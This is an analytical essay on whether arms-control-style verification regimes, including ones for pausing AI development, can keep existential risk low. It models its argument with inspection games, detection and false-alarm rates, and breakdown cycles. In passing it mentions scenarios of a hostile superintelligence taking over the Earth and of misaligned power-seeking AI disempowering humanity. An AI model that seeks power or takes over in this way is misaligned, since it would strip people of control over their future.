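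In a comment under *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Chappell replied that such scenarios are not remotely as credible as the time of perils. He seems right, because people want to survive and will work to lower the risk, while hardly anyone would work towards a future of compulsory carols. But the wish to survive supports the first three claims more than the fourth, since wanting permanent safety does not explain how any institution could provide it.

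The fourth claim also matters more than it may seem. Suppose the risk falls to 0.01% a century but returns to 20% in every fiftieth century, perhaps because a new weapon appears or an agreement breaks down. Humanity's chance of surviving 1,000 centuries would then be about 1%, compared with 90% if the risk stayed at 0.01%.

Much of this dispute is irrelevant to a verification regime. A small chance of a very low floor can make the expected length of the future large, which may be an excellent reason to build the regime, but it doesn't make the regime likely to work. In the example with a 10% chance of a 0.01% floor, humanity has a 43% chance of surviving 100 centuries and a 9% chance of surviving 1,000. An even chance of surviving 1,000 centuries would require at least 55% confidence in the lower floor.

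### Agreements that only have to last for a time

A more promising reply is that the regime may not have to last for 100 centuries, because the danger it guards against may be temporary. This may also answer Thorstad's question of whether anyone can imagine today's institutions, or their descendants, still guarding against catastrophe millions of years from now.

A *state risk* lasts as long as the situation that causes it. Two countries that keep nuclear weapons ready to launch face a state risk every year. A *transition risk* comes from a change, such as the arrival of a dangerous technology before anyone has a defence against it, and ends when the change is complete.

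An estimate of risk per century may not show whether the risk is ongoing or comes from a one-time transition. Suppose humanity must at some point make a transition that has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and there is a 10% chance of the transition happening in any given century. The risk of catastrophe in the first century is 2%. If that risk recurred every century, as a state risk would, the chance of surviving 100 centuries would be 13%. But humanity makes the transition only once, so its chance of survival never falls below 80%.

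This could make the standard for a verification regime much easier to meet. Suppose the regime has to hold for three centuries, after which other protections keep the risk at 0.01% a century. For a 90% chance of surviving 100 centuries, the risk under the regime can be as high as 3.1% a century, about 30 times the limit for a regime that has to last all 100 centuries.

The drawback is that long-term survival then depends on the other protections. If they left a hazard of 0.2% a century, humanity would miss the 90% standard even if the regime had been perfect. They also have to arrive on time. If they took ten centuries instead of three, with the hazard at 3.1% a century until then, the chance of surviving 100 centuries would fall to 72%.

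Shulman's list of reasons to expect lower risk, in the EA Forum entry on the time of perils, includes several protections that might take over:

- Wealth and technology could make people immune to natural disasters.
- Cheap detection, barriers and sterilization could stop biological threats.
- Countries that stay out of a nuclear war could become able to withstand a nuclear winter.
- Small local supply chains could let industry recover from disruption.
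- Settlements in space could survive a disaster on Earth.
- AI systems that reliably pursue human goals ("aligned" AI) could block those that don't.

Most of these would limit the damage from a violation and could protect people even when inspectors miss it, which makes them substitutes for verification. Shulman also expects AI police to enforce treaties, but they would be a verification regime themselves and would need a low enough failure rate.

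Thorstad is sceptical about settlements in space. They would protect humanity well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession, but Ord puts the natural risk for the next century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all risks together. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against a hostile superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth, and he thinks people able to kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably send it to other planets too. Settlements many light years apart might have years to prepare for an approaching danger, but he doesn't expect them to exist for many millennia. A regime that had to last until then would need a hazard almost as low as that of a permanent one.

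*High risk, low reward* sets aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, examined it in a 2023 report by David Bernard. He lists 18 premises that the strongest version of the argument may require:

- Six premises concern the present danger. Companies or governments will be able to build AI systems that plan strategically, and will have strong incentives to deploy them. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones, some misaligned systems will seek power, and some of those will permanently disempower humanity. Other dangers are serious but will not destroy humanity first.
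- Five concern the fall in risk. Aligned AI will be able to deal with the other existential risks and with misaligned AI, it will stay aligned indefinitely, no bad actor will ever control it, and no unknown danger will defeat it.
- Five concern the value of the future. AI will create a great deal of value, human lives will be good, animals' lives will not be too bad, digital minds will matter morally and fare well enough, and humanity will not meet aliens.
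- Two are moral: value adds up across lives, and future lives count for nearly as much as present ones.

Bernard gives no probabilities for the individual premises and says that some may be unnecessary. Still, he thinks a low probability for the whole argument is reasonable, and warns that people who rely on it alone may have to base decisions on a chance below 1%. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all 18 are true would be 1.8%.

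But an exit from the time of perils requires much less than an overwhelmingly valuable future. Whether the risk falls and stays low depends mainly on the five premises in the second group, and if each has a probability of 80%, multiplying them gives 33%. Even these premises may be stronger than necessary, because "indefinitely" and "ever" are conditions for a permanent exit. An exit for 100 centuries only requires that failures be rare enough over that time.

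AI may not remove the need for verification either, because the protection it offers could itself depend on inspection. Bernard notes that if biological attack becomes much easier than defence, AI might have to prevent people from using biological weapons, and that the necessary surveillance might be politically unacceptable.

### What engineering can achieve

A hazard of 0.1% a century may be achievable, even though current estimates are near 20%. Reaching it would take a 200-fold reduction, and engineers have made many machines hundreds of times more reliable. In computing, each independent repetition of a check can halve the chance of an undetected error, so ten repetitions can reduce it about a thousandfold. People also have a stronger motive to prevent their own extinction than to prevent an aeroplane crash.

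The improvement in aircraft safety is a good reason not to dismiss low failure rates as impossible, but they are harder to achieve in verification for two reasons. Aircraft became safer partly because investigators could study crashes and change the next design, while nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards. Also, a government that wants to cheat will look for whatever the inspectors check least, a problem engineers don't face with metal fatigue.

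Safety technology can also create new dangers. Thorstad's example is a system for deflecting asteroids, which could also be used to push one towards the Earth. He points out that leading writers on existential risk, including Ord, oppose developing such systems for that reason. Inspection has a similar problem if, as Coe and Vaynman argue, better monitoring also reveals military weaknesses.

However, a regime could combine better detection with other improvements. It could cut the risk roughly 200-fold by making attempted violations five times rarer, ten times less likely to be missed, and four times less likely to end in catastrophe if they succeed.

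## Turning missed violations into a catastrophe rate

A miss rate is not itself a hazard. The hazard from missed violations is the product of three factors:

hazard = attempts per century × miss rate × chance that a successful violation ends in catastrophe.

With two attempts a century, a miss rate of 10% and a 5% chance of catastrophe after each success, the hazard is 2 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1% a century. (These inputs are illustrative, as are later ones in this section without a named source.) A violation would succeed about once every five centuries. Reaching the target of 0.1% a century would require cutting the product tenfold, through any one of the three factors or a combination of them.

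Strictly, the product is the expected number of catastrophes per century, which is close to the hazard when both are small. With 20 attempts per century, a 50% miss rate and a 20% chance that a missed attempt causes a catastrophe, the product is 2, which cannot be a probability. If the attempts came at random, the hazard would be 86%.

Average rates can give a misleading hazard. Suppose one of the two attempts each century is minor. It has a 19% chance of escaping detection and cannot cause a catastrophe. The other is serious, with a 1% chance of escaping detection and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The average miss rate is still 10% and the average chance of catastrophe is still 5%, but the hazard is only 0.1% a century. If the two chances of escaping detection were swapped, the averages would stay the same but the hazard would be 1.9%. The last factor in the formula must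 therefore describe the violations that escape detection, which may differ from the ones that people attempt.

Serious violations may be easier to detect than minor ones. Coe and Vaynman write that under the naval treaties between the world wars, spies could not detect small excesses in tonnage, but the British Admiralty was confident it would notice large ones. Krass similarly argues in *Verification* (1985) that verification deters secret violations of military significance but does little to stop governments from stretching the limits slightly.

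However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a rational violator will take the route with the lowest chance of detection, so the whole regime detects violations about as well as its weakest part does. If inspectors miss 2% of violations on each of four routes and 30% on a fifth, the formula should use 30% rather than the average of 7.6%.

### Detection in time

Because a late discovery counts as a miss, the miss rate also depends on how quickly violations are detected. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, estimates in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) that a state would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components. Starting from spent reactor fuel would take one to three months, and starting from low-enriched uranium would take three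 to twelve months. These estimates assume that the state has already built the necessary plants and tested the other parts of the bomb. Under the same assumptions, the time allowed for detection should roughly match these conversion times, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

Suppose that inspectors always notice missing plutonium when they visit, and that a state needs ten days to make it into components. If they come on the first of every month, a state that takes the metal on the second will always finish before they return, so the miss rate is 100%. Random visits do better. If they come at an average rate of m per day, the chance of at least one visit within a window of w days is

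1 − e^(−mw).

Random visits every 30 days on average would catch 28% of such diversions. Cutting the miss rate to 10% would take a visit every 4.3 days. With a window of 90 days instead of ten, a visit every 39 days would be enough.

The window can also shrink while an agreement is in force. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in the development of advanced AI by two rival countries, one of them ahead. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader must detect this and restart before the follower catches up. In Gan's main example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later, because both countries keep adding computing hardware and the follower would progress faster if it resumed work later. Monitoring that would miss 10% of violations at the start would miss 33% by then, even if it worked as well as before,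 because it would have less time to detect them.

Somebody also has to act on what the inspectors find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to enforce international AI agreements, stops at detection and doesn't specify the response. But detecting a violation doesn't make it less dangerous unless someone stops it. If inspectors detect 90% of violations in time and governments fail to act on a tenth of those, 19% of all violations go unstopped.

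Gan's model shows why a government might not respond to cheating. The leader's only possible response is to resume its own development, which makes a catastrophe more likely for everyone. In a version where a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting. Its threat to restart therefore isn't credible, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months, when safety research has made a race less dangerous.

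### How the miss rate changes the number of attempts

So far the number of attempts has been a fixed input, but governments are less likely to cheat if they expect to be caught. The IAEA lists deterrence among the aims of its inspections but calls the effect "essentially non-quantifiable". Game theorists have tried to identify at least the threshold at which deterrence begins.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a simple rule. Let a state gain d from undetected cheating and lose b if inspectors catch it, compared with complying. If β is the miss rate, cheating is worth dβ − b(1 − β) on average, so the state complies when

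β < b/(b + d).

If the gain equals the penalty, any miss rate below 50% is enough to deter a violation. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the miss rate must be below 10%. A small change in the miss rate can therefore change the number of attempts abruptly. Such a state might make no attempts when the miss rate is 9% and constant attempts when it is 11%.

Early detection makes cheating less attractive by reducing what the cheater gains. Avenhaus considers a facility that inspectors check thoroughly at the end of each year, and assumes a violator's gain grows steadily until detection. With no other inspections, the penalty must at least equal a full year's gain to deter cheating. Adding one inspection during the year, with a 10% chance of missing a violation already under way, lowers the necessary penalty to about 53% of that gain if there are no false alarms. If the state cannot tell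 whether the extra inspection has happened yet, about 41% is enough. These results depend on gains building up gradually, so they would not hold for a weapon that becomes decisive within days.

Coe and Vaynman model the same decision for a state that is bargaining with a rival. One state, A, monitors the other, B, which can invest secretly in new arms. A's monitoring can miss an investment but gives no false alarms. Under a deal, B stays unarmed and A offers B better terms in their dispute; if A detects cheating, the deal ends. When A relies only on its own intelligence, their Proposition 2 states that a deal is possible if and only if

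δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

The symbols mean the following:

- δ is the value of a payoff in the next period relative to the same payoff now, and is below 1.
- λ is the chance that one period of secret investment produces the new arms.
- τ is the chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded.
- k is what one period of investment costs B.
- W is the value to B of a conflict once it has the new arms.
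- V is the value to B of the situation after the deal ends.
- S is the surplus from the deal, meaning what is left of the total value in dispute, 1/(1 − δ), after subtracting V and A's own value without the deal.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the chance of success times the prize, W − V, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the most B can lose by cheating. A can offer B up to S for complying. A withdraws this offer if the investment succeeds, which becomes public at once, or if the investment fails and A detects it.

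Solving for τ gives the smallest detection probability that deters:

τ = {[λ(W − V) − k/δ]/S − λ}/(1 − λ).

Suppose δ is 0.95, so that everything in dispute is worth 20 in total. Suppose also that the states' values without a deal are 11 for A and 8 for B, which leaves a surplus of 1. If k is 0.1, λ is 10% and W is 13, the prize is 5 and the smallest sufficient τ is about 33%. The table repeats the calculation for other prizes and chances of success.

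| Prize, W − V | λ = 5% | λ = 10% | λ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none needed | none needed | 12% |
| 5 | 10% | 33% | 87% |
| 8 | 26% | 66% | impossible |
| 11.5 | 44% | impossible | impossible |

In the cells marked "impossible", the formula gives a probability above 100%. With a prize of 11.5 and a λ of 10%, for example, it gives 105%.

These probabilities apply to a single period, but B can keep investing until it either succeeds or is caught. Its chance of succeeding first, which is the miss rate in the sense of the hazard formula, is

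λ/[λ + τ(1 − λ)].

When λ is 10% and τ is 33%, the miss rate is 25%. If investing costs nothing, the highest miss rate that still deters cheating is S/(W − V), the reward for complying divided by the prize for succeeding at it. This is Avenhaus's rule again, with the lost surplus as the penalty.

It also explains the impossible cells. Even perfect monitoring misses a programme that succeeds in its first period, so the miss rate can't be lower than λ. If B has a 20% chance of immediate success, and the prize is eight times the reward for complying, B will cheat however good the inspectors are. Coe and Vaynman assume that periods are short and λ is small, and conclude that some level of imperfect monitoring will always be enough, provided monitoring has no military side effects. The assumption is reasonable for battleships, which took years to build, but less safe for a weapon that a state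 could finish before anyone had time to respond.

The more a state could gain by cheating, the better detection must be to deter it. Coe and Vaynman give the example that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs would shift the balance of power less. Agreements against existential dangers may be among the hardest to enforce by deterrence, since the forbidden capability could give its owner a decisive advantage.

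### Why states may refuse enough monitoring

If A's own intelligence is too poor, B can raise τ by admitting inspectors, but if A learns too much from them, it would do better by attacking than by honouring the deal. If deterrence requires more monitoring than B can safely allow, the two states can't reach a deal, even though both would gain from one that worked.

Coe and Vaynman's most detailed example is Iraq between the Gulf War of 1991 and the invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal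 security. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to such sites, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

The evidence that Saddam feared the inspections is strong and includes captured recordings of him and his officials discussing the danger. It is harder to establish Coe and Vaynman's further claim that, without this fear, the United States could have confirmed Iraq's compliance and would not have invaded. The United States wanted to remove Saddam as well as disarm him, so it might have found other reasons for war.

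Better instruments can sometimes ease the conflict. During the Cold War, the superpowers rejected "anytime, anywhere" inspections for their treaty on intermediate-range missiles but later agreed on narrower ones, including a sensor at a factory gate that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. But narrower inspections leave gaps. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested the high explosives needed for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman think a deal that opened those bases might have been too dangerous for Iran to accept. They may be right, but a violator trying to avoid detection would start with the places inspectors can't enter.

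### Why cheating can persist when inspection is costly

Inspectors also need a reason to keep inspecting. If everybody complies, inspections look like a waste of money, but if they stop, cheating becomes worthwhile again. Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when the United States government commissioned work on how to police a ban on nuclear tests. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) presents one of the first models of how an inspector should use a fixed number of inspections when there are more suspicious events than inspections.

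Avenhaus uses ticket checks on public transport in Munich to illustrate the basic difficulty. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine for travelling without one is €60, and each check costs the operator €1.20. If inspectors check 5% of passengers, the average fine for a trip without a ticket is €3, the same as the fare, so passengers have no reason to prefer paying or cheating. If 2% of passengers cheat, the average check brings in €1.20 in fines, exactly what it costs, so the operator has no reason to check more or fewer. At these rates, neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, and 2% of passengers go on cheating indefinitely. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) notes that such games typically have an equilibrium of this kind, in which both sides act partly at random.

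A similar calculation applies to a treaty. Suppose an inspectorate decides each year whether to inspect, and its inspections never miss a violation. If stopping a violation is worth 200 times the cost of an inspection, the inspectorate is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the chance of a violation is 1 in 200 a year, or an average of 0.5 violations a century. If the reward for cheating is nine times the penalty, the state is indifferent between cheating and complying when inspectors come in 90% of years, so 10% of violations are missed. If each undetected violation has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the hazard is 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.25% a century. This hazard would never fall, and humanity would have a 78% chance of surviving 100 centuries.

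If the inspectors took full account of the danger to humanity, stopping a violation would be worth far more than 200 inspections, and the equilibrium rate of cheating would be tiny. But inspectorates depend for their budgets on governments, which may count only the harm to their own countries, or only the harm likely before the next election.

Better technology doesn't necessarily reduce the miss rate in this situation. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, finds that, paradoxically, inspectors will use verification technology less often the better it is. Suppose that a 45% chance of detection leaves a state indifferent between cheating and complying. Inspectors whose instruments detect 50% of violations when used have to use them 90% of the time to reach that chance. If the instruments detect 90%, inspectors need to use them only half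 the time. The miss rate is 55% in both cases. Better instruments would still reduce the number of attempted violations, because inspections would be worthwhile even if states cheated less often.

The steady cheating disappears if the inspector can make a binding commitment to keep inspecting. Michael Maschler showed this in the 1960s, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends the result to a version of Dresher's game. If the inspector commits to the equilibrium strategy, the other side complies for as long as inspections remain. This limit matters for treaties that allow a fixed number of visits a year, because a state that can count them knows when none are left. Avenhaus finds that a credible public announcement of the inspection policy can also bring about compliance, even when false alarms are possible.

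Such a commitment is hard to keep for centuries. Once the other side complies, the inspector would save money and avoid disputes by quietly stopping inspections, and the temptation probably grows with every generation that sees no violations. A treaty that made inspections automatic and paid for them in advance would be more credible than one that made them depend on each year's budget.

### Governments that deterrence does not reach

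A verification regime can deter cheating even when most attempts would succeed, but it then gives little protection against anyone it fails to deter. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make the follower comply at the start of the pause, though a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that miss rate to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would accept. The most monitoring that both would accept still leaves a miss rate of 51%.

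How many such governments there are is therefore a crucial question. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, distinguishes three types of treaty partner:

- *Compliers* keep the treaty whether or not anyone checks.
- *Deterrables* would most like to cheat undetected, but prefer complying to being caught.
- *Violators* cheat whatever the inspectors do, either because they prefer even a detected violation to compliance or because no available system is good enough to deter them.

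Inspectors who don't know which type of government they face can only assign a probability to each. Suppose 20 governments able to commit a dangerous violation come to power each century, and each makes one attempt unless deterred. Suppose also that 68% are compliers, 30% deterrables and 2% violators. The miss rate is 10% and the chance of catastrophe after a successful attempt is 5%, as before.

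| Regime | Attempts per century | Miss rate | Hazard per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deters nobody | 6.4 | 10% | 3.2% |
| Deters all deterrables | 0.4 | 10% | 0.2% |
| Deters all deterrables, but only just | 0.4 | 68% | 1.4% |

If the miss rate stays at 10%, deterrence reduces the hazard sixteenfold, and humanity has an 82% chance of surviving 100 centuries. At the 68% miss rate in Gan's example, violators alone lower that chance to about 25%.

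Aiming for the exact point at which deterrence begins would also be risky. Weissenberger notes that a small error at that point can cause a large loss, because the actors who can be deterred all switch from complying to cheating at once. An inspector can't measure how much a foreign government wants a forbidden weapon, so a sensible verification regime would detect more violations than the calculation requires.

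Weissenberger also asks when it is better not to verify at all. In January 1991, relations between the United States and the Soviet Union had improved so much that some experts wanted less verification. If there are no violators, Weissenberger's rule is to verify only when the probability that the partner is deterrable exceeds the chance of a false accusation multiplied by the harm it does, on a scale where an undetected violation does a harm of 1. With a 10% chance of a false accusation and a harm of 0.5, that probability would have to exceed 5%. But if an undetected violation could end humanity's prospects, the relative harm of a false accusation would be much smaller. If it were 0.001, with the same 10% chance of a false accusation, any probability above 0.01% would justify verification. A partner's type can also change with its leaders, so trust in one government is a poor reason to dismantle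 a system that will also be used to monitor its successors.

Inspections that miss 25% of violations can therefore still deter almost all of them if every government capable of a dangerous violation can be deterred, expects a response, and believes the inspections will continue. But if violators keep coming to power at a steady rate, or inspectors relax whenever cheating becomes rare, the hazard has a floor unless the miss rate or the chance that a missed violation causes a catastrophe keeps falling. With 0.4 attempts a century, a 10% miss rate, and a 5% chance of catastrophe per missed violation, the floor is 0.2% a century. That is about twice the hazard allowed for a 90% chance of surviving 100 centuries, and it leaves out any danger from false alarms or from years without an agreement.

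## Counting false alarms and the years without an agreement

False alarms add to the residual hazard, as missed violations do. A false alarm can end an agreement that everyone is keeping, and the dangers the agreement held back then return until governments restore it.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a state violates an agreement in 1% of years, and inspectors detect 90% of violations but raise a false alarm in 5% of the years when the state complies. (These figures are illustrative, as are later ones in this section without a named source.) In 10,000 years, inspectors would catch 90 of 100 violations and raise 495 false alarms in the 9,900 years of compliance. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, would be correct.

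The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, applies to treaties. In terms of odds,

odds of a violation after an alarm = odds before it × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate).

Here the odds before the alarm are 1 to 99 and the ratio is 18, so the odds afterwards are 18 to 99. An official who already thought that the state cheats in 20% of years would conclude from the same alarm that there was an 82% chance it had cheated. O'Neill points out that two groups can therefore reason correctly from the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, as may have happened in American arguments about Soviet compliance during the 1980s.

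Successful deterrence makes an alarm less likely to be correct. If violations became ten times rarer and the instruments stayed the same, fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct. Better instruments may not prevent this. In O'Neill's main example, an inspector replaces an instrument that detects 30% of violations and gives false alarms 20% of the time with one that detects 76% and gives false alarms 10% of the time. Because the inspected state knows about the change, it cheats 12% of the time instead of 53%. But only 50% of alarms are now correct, down from 63%. O'Neill therefore thinks that officials in the Reagan administration were wrong to judge verification by how little ambiguity it left. The new instrument leaves more doubt after an alarm, but it prevents most of the cheating, and when it gives no alarm, the chance of a hidden violation is 3% instead of 50%.

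By the usual decision rule, a government should respond to a suspected violation when its probability exceeds F/(F + M), where F is the harm from a false accusation and M is the harm from letting a violation pass. If M is ten times F, the threshold is about 9%, so an alarm with a 15% chance of being right justifies a response, even though 85% of such responses would be mistaken. When a missed violation could be catastrophic, the threshold is low enough that reasonable governments will often accuse parties that have complied.

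### Setting the alarm threshold

Inspectors can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but they will then miss more violations. Weissenberger gives the example of a treaty that limits the size of underground nuclear tests. Inspectors estimate the size from seismic readings and challenge any test that appears to exceed a chosen threshold. If the threshold is high, most measurement errors won't lead to a false accusation, but some real violations will also go unchallenged.

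The table shows this trade-off for a single instrument. Its errors follow a bell curve, and the second row matches the example above.

| False-alarm rate | Miss rate | False alarms per century | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 20 | 5% |
| 5% | 10% | 5 | 15% |
| 1% | 27% | 1 | 42% |
| 0.1% | 57% | 0.1 | 81% |

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because an inspector could reach 100% detection by declaring a violation every year. O'Neill notes that in 1979 the American intelligence community rated verification by the chance of detection alone, and gave its top rating, "high confidence", to anything above 90%.

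Both ends of the table can be bad for deterrence. Weissenberger's model implies that a state complies only if compliance protects it from accusation. In a simple version, an accusation costs the state the same amount whether it is guilty or not, and the state complies if

gain from cheating < (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate) × cost of an accusation.

The term in brackets is the amount by which cheating raises the chance of an accusation. If the gain is half the cost, the two error rates must add up to less than 50%. The first three rows of the table meet this condition, but the last does not, because inspectors miss too many violations. A false-alarm rate of 60% would also fail, since a state that expects to be accused anyway has little reason to comply.

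### Why honest parties punish each other

Ignoring alarms would not work even if most of them are false, as Green and Porter (1984) explain in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. They study a cartel, a group of firms that agree to produce less so that prices stay high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce. The price falls if a firm cheats, but also if customers happen to buy less.

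The firms in the model agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the agreement. A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but makes a period of low profits more likely. If the firms choose the trigger price and the length of the punishment well, the expected loss offsets the gain and no firm cheats.

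Every punishment in this equilibrium is therefore a response to weak demand, and the firms know it. They punish anyway because cheating would become profitable if they excused a low price whenever they believed everyone had been honest. In Green and Porter's example, the trigger has a 2.5% chance of going off each week, and each price war lasts ten weeks. The cartel breaks down about once a year and spends a fifth of its time in price wars, although no firm breaks the agreement. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for a cartel of American railways in the 1880s.

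Rival states face the same kind of noise. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson list imperfect intelligence and problems of interpretation and control among the uncertainties that complicate attempts to slow an arms race. A government that does not fully control its own forces may appear to break a promise it meant to keep.

Making the punishment milder can increase the total time lost to breakdowns. Suppose the gain from cheating is 42% of the loss from a breakdown. By the condition above, the threshold in the last row of the table, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, is just strict enough to deter cheating. If the parties then agree to make every breakdown 40% shorter, the loss from each one falls by 40%, and the gain from cheating becomes 70% of that loss. To keep deterring cheating, they need a more sensitive alarm, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Breakdowns between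 honest parties become nearly ten times as frequent, and the total time lost to them rises about sixfold.

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti found the same pattern in the cartel model. In *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (1986), they showed that the best symmetric arrangements can use only two levels of production. Pearce explains why in a passage quoted in the blog post *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2005). Punishing more often but less severely is usually inefficient, because the wider range of signals that triggers punishment distinguishes less well between good and bad behaviour. The firms should therefore either continue as before or switch to the worst outcome they can credibly threaten.

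Delay also weakens a punishment. If a government counts each year's losses as 10% less important than the previous year's, a penalty that arrives ten years late matters only 35% as much as an immediate one. A leader who expects to be out of office by then may ignore it entirely.

However, the harshest punishment, ending cooperation forever after one bad signal, is a poor choice for an agreement that has to last for centuries. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare show that very patient players gain almost nothing from cooperating under this rule, because a bad signal eventually comes. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, such a treaty would last 20 years on average and have a 0.6% chance of surviving a century. The slides suggest a more tolerant rule, under which a bad signal ends cooperation only with some probability.

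States could also forgive single incidents but keep count of them. In *Cooperation Dynamics in Repeated Games of Adverse Selection*, Escobar and Llanes (2015) describe equilibria in which players forgive hostile acts but punish once the number becomes suspiciously high. Suppose a treaty requires three alarms within ten years before anyone responds. With a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest state has about a 1% chance of setting off a response in a given decade. A state that cheats every year reaches three alarms in a little over three years on average. This rule could work against a slow build-up of missiles, but it would be useless against a weapon that a state could finish in one year.

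The harm from false alarms is easy to overlook because many models exclude them. Like Coe and Vaynman, Gan assumes that every reported violation is real. In Gan's main example of a pause in AI development, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries keep to the pause and 40% if both race. If there were also a 20% chance that a false report restarted the race, the overall risk would rise to 16%, even though neither country had cheated.

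### Breakdown and repair

The danger from broken agreements depends on how much time the world spends without one. If an agreement lasts U years on average and governments need D years on average to restore it, then

share of time outside the agreement = D/(U + D).

Green and Porter use an equivalent formula for their cartel. The average hazard is roughly

share inside × hazard inside + share outside × hazard outside.

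If an agreement breaks down after every 50 years in force and takes five years to restore, the world spends 5/55 of the time, or 9.1%, without one. This example assumes that detection is perfect and that the hazard is zero while the agreement is in force and 20% a century when it is not. Since 20% a century corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.223, the average hazard is 0.091 × 0.223, or about 2% a century. Humanity would have a 13% chance of surviving 100 centuries. This hazard is ten times the 0.2% a century from missed violations in the previous section's example with 0.4 attempts a century.

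This calculation needs only the average lengths if every year without an agreement is equally dangerous. If the danger grows while rivals rearm, long gaps account for a larger share of the danger than of the time. For example, if the yearly danger rose in proportion to the time since the breakdown, a ten-year gap would be four times as dangerous as a five-year one.

Nuclear arms control has come close to this pattern. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. It kept to the limits on warheads but stopped inspections and notifications. According to CENJOWS (2026), an Indian defence research centre, this left the two largest arsenals without a working verification framework for the first time since 1972. The framework had lasted about 50 years, and the gap has now lasted almost four. A single cycle cannot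 establish an average, but it makes the example's figures look less arbitrary. The Strategist's *Weakening nuclear arms control increases risks of crisis escalation* (2026) predicts that the treaty's expiry will bring shorter warning times and less transparency, so the danger would increase even if neither side built another weapon.

The same calculation gives the shortest average cycle that meets a target:

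years from one breakdown to the next = gap length × rate outside ÷ target rate.

| Length of each gap | Hazard outside, per century | Cycle needed for 0.1% a century | Cycle needed for 0.01% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20% | 1,100 years | 11,000 years |
| 1 year | 20% | 220 years | 2,200 years |
| 5 years | 2% | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| 1 year | 2% | 20 years | 200 years |

For the hazard to fall to 0.01% a century, with five-year gaps between agreements and a hazard of 20% a century during those gaps, breakdowns could happen only about once in 11,000 years. An inspectorate that raised five false alarms a century would raise about 550 in that time. Only one of them could end the agreement, and nothing else could, including a change of government, an unrelated war or a real violation. If breakdowns continue at any constant rate, the hazard cannot fall below a fixed level,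 so the regime cannot permanently end the time of perils.

Inspectors cannot solve this problem by adjusting the threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose there is one attempted violation a century, 5% of missed violations end in catastrophe, and one false alarm in ten leads to five years without an agreement, which carries a 1.1% risk of catastrophe. At an annual false-alarm rate of 20%, the risk per century is about 2.2% from false alarms and 0.1% from missed violations. At a rate of 0.1%, the risk from false alarms is almost nothing, but the risk from missed violations is 2.8%. The total risk is lowest, at about 1% a century, when the false-alarm rate is about 4%. Making it much lower would require better instruments or a better way of responding to alarms.

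### Making gaps rarer, shorter and less dangerous

Checking each alarm again before anyone responds would prevent many breakdowns. O'Neill suggests adding a right to drill for radioactivity wherever seismic readings indicate a forbidden nuclear test. Drilling would almost eliminate false alarms but might miss some explosions. In the example at the start of this section, if a second check had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, alarms confirmed by both checks would be right 77% of the time, but 19% of violations would escape detection.

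Cutting false alarms can also encourage some cheating. In another of O'Neill's examples, the inspector accuses more cautiously with a better instrument, and the chance of cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3%. Both sides still prefer the new instrument because it makes false accusations much rarer and barely weakens detection. The instrument would be less attractive if the extra violations could end in catastrophe.

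An agreement will also break down less often if leaving it early brings little advantage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares possible types of AI agreement to find which would least increase the first defector's chance of winning the race. A smaller advantage would also help with false alarms, because a government with little to fear from being second can take time to investigate.

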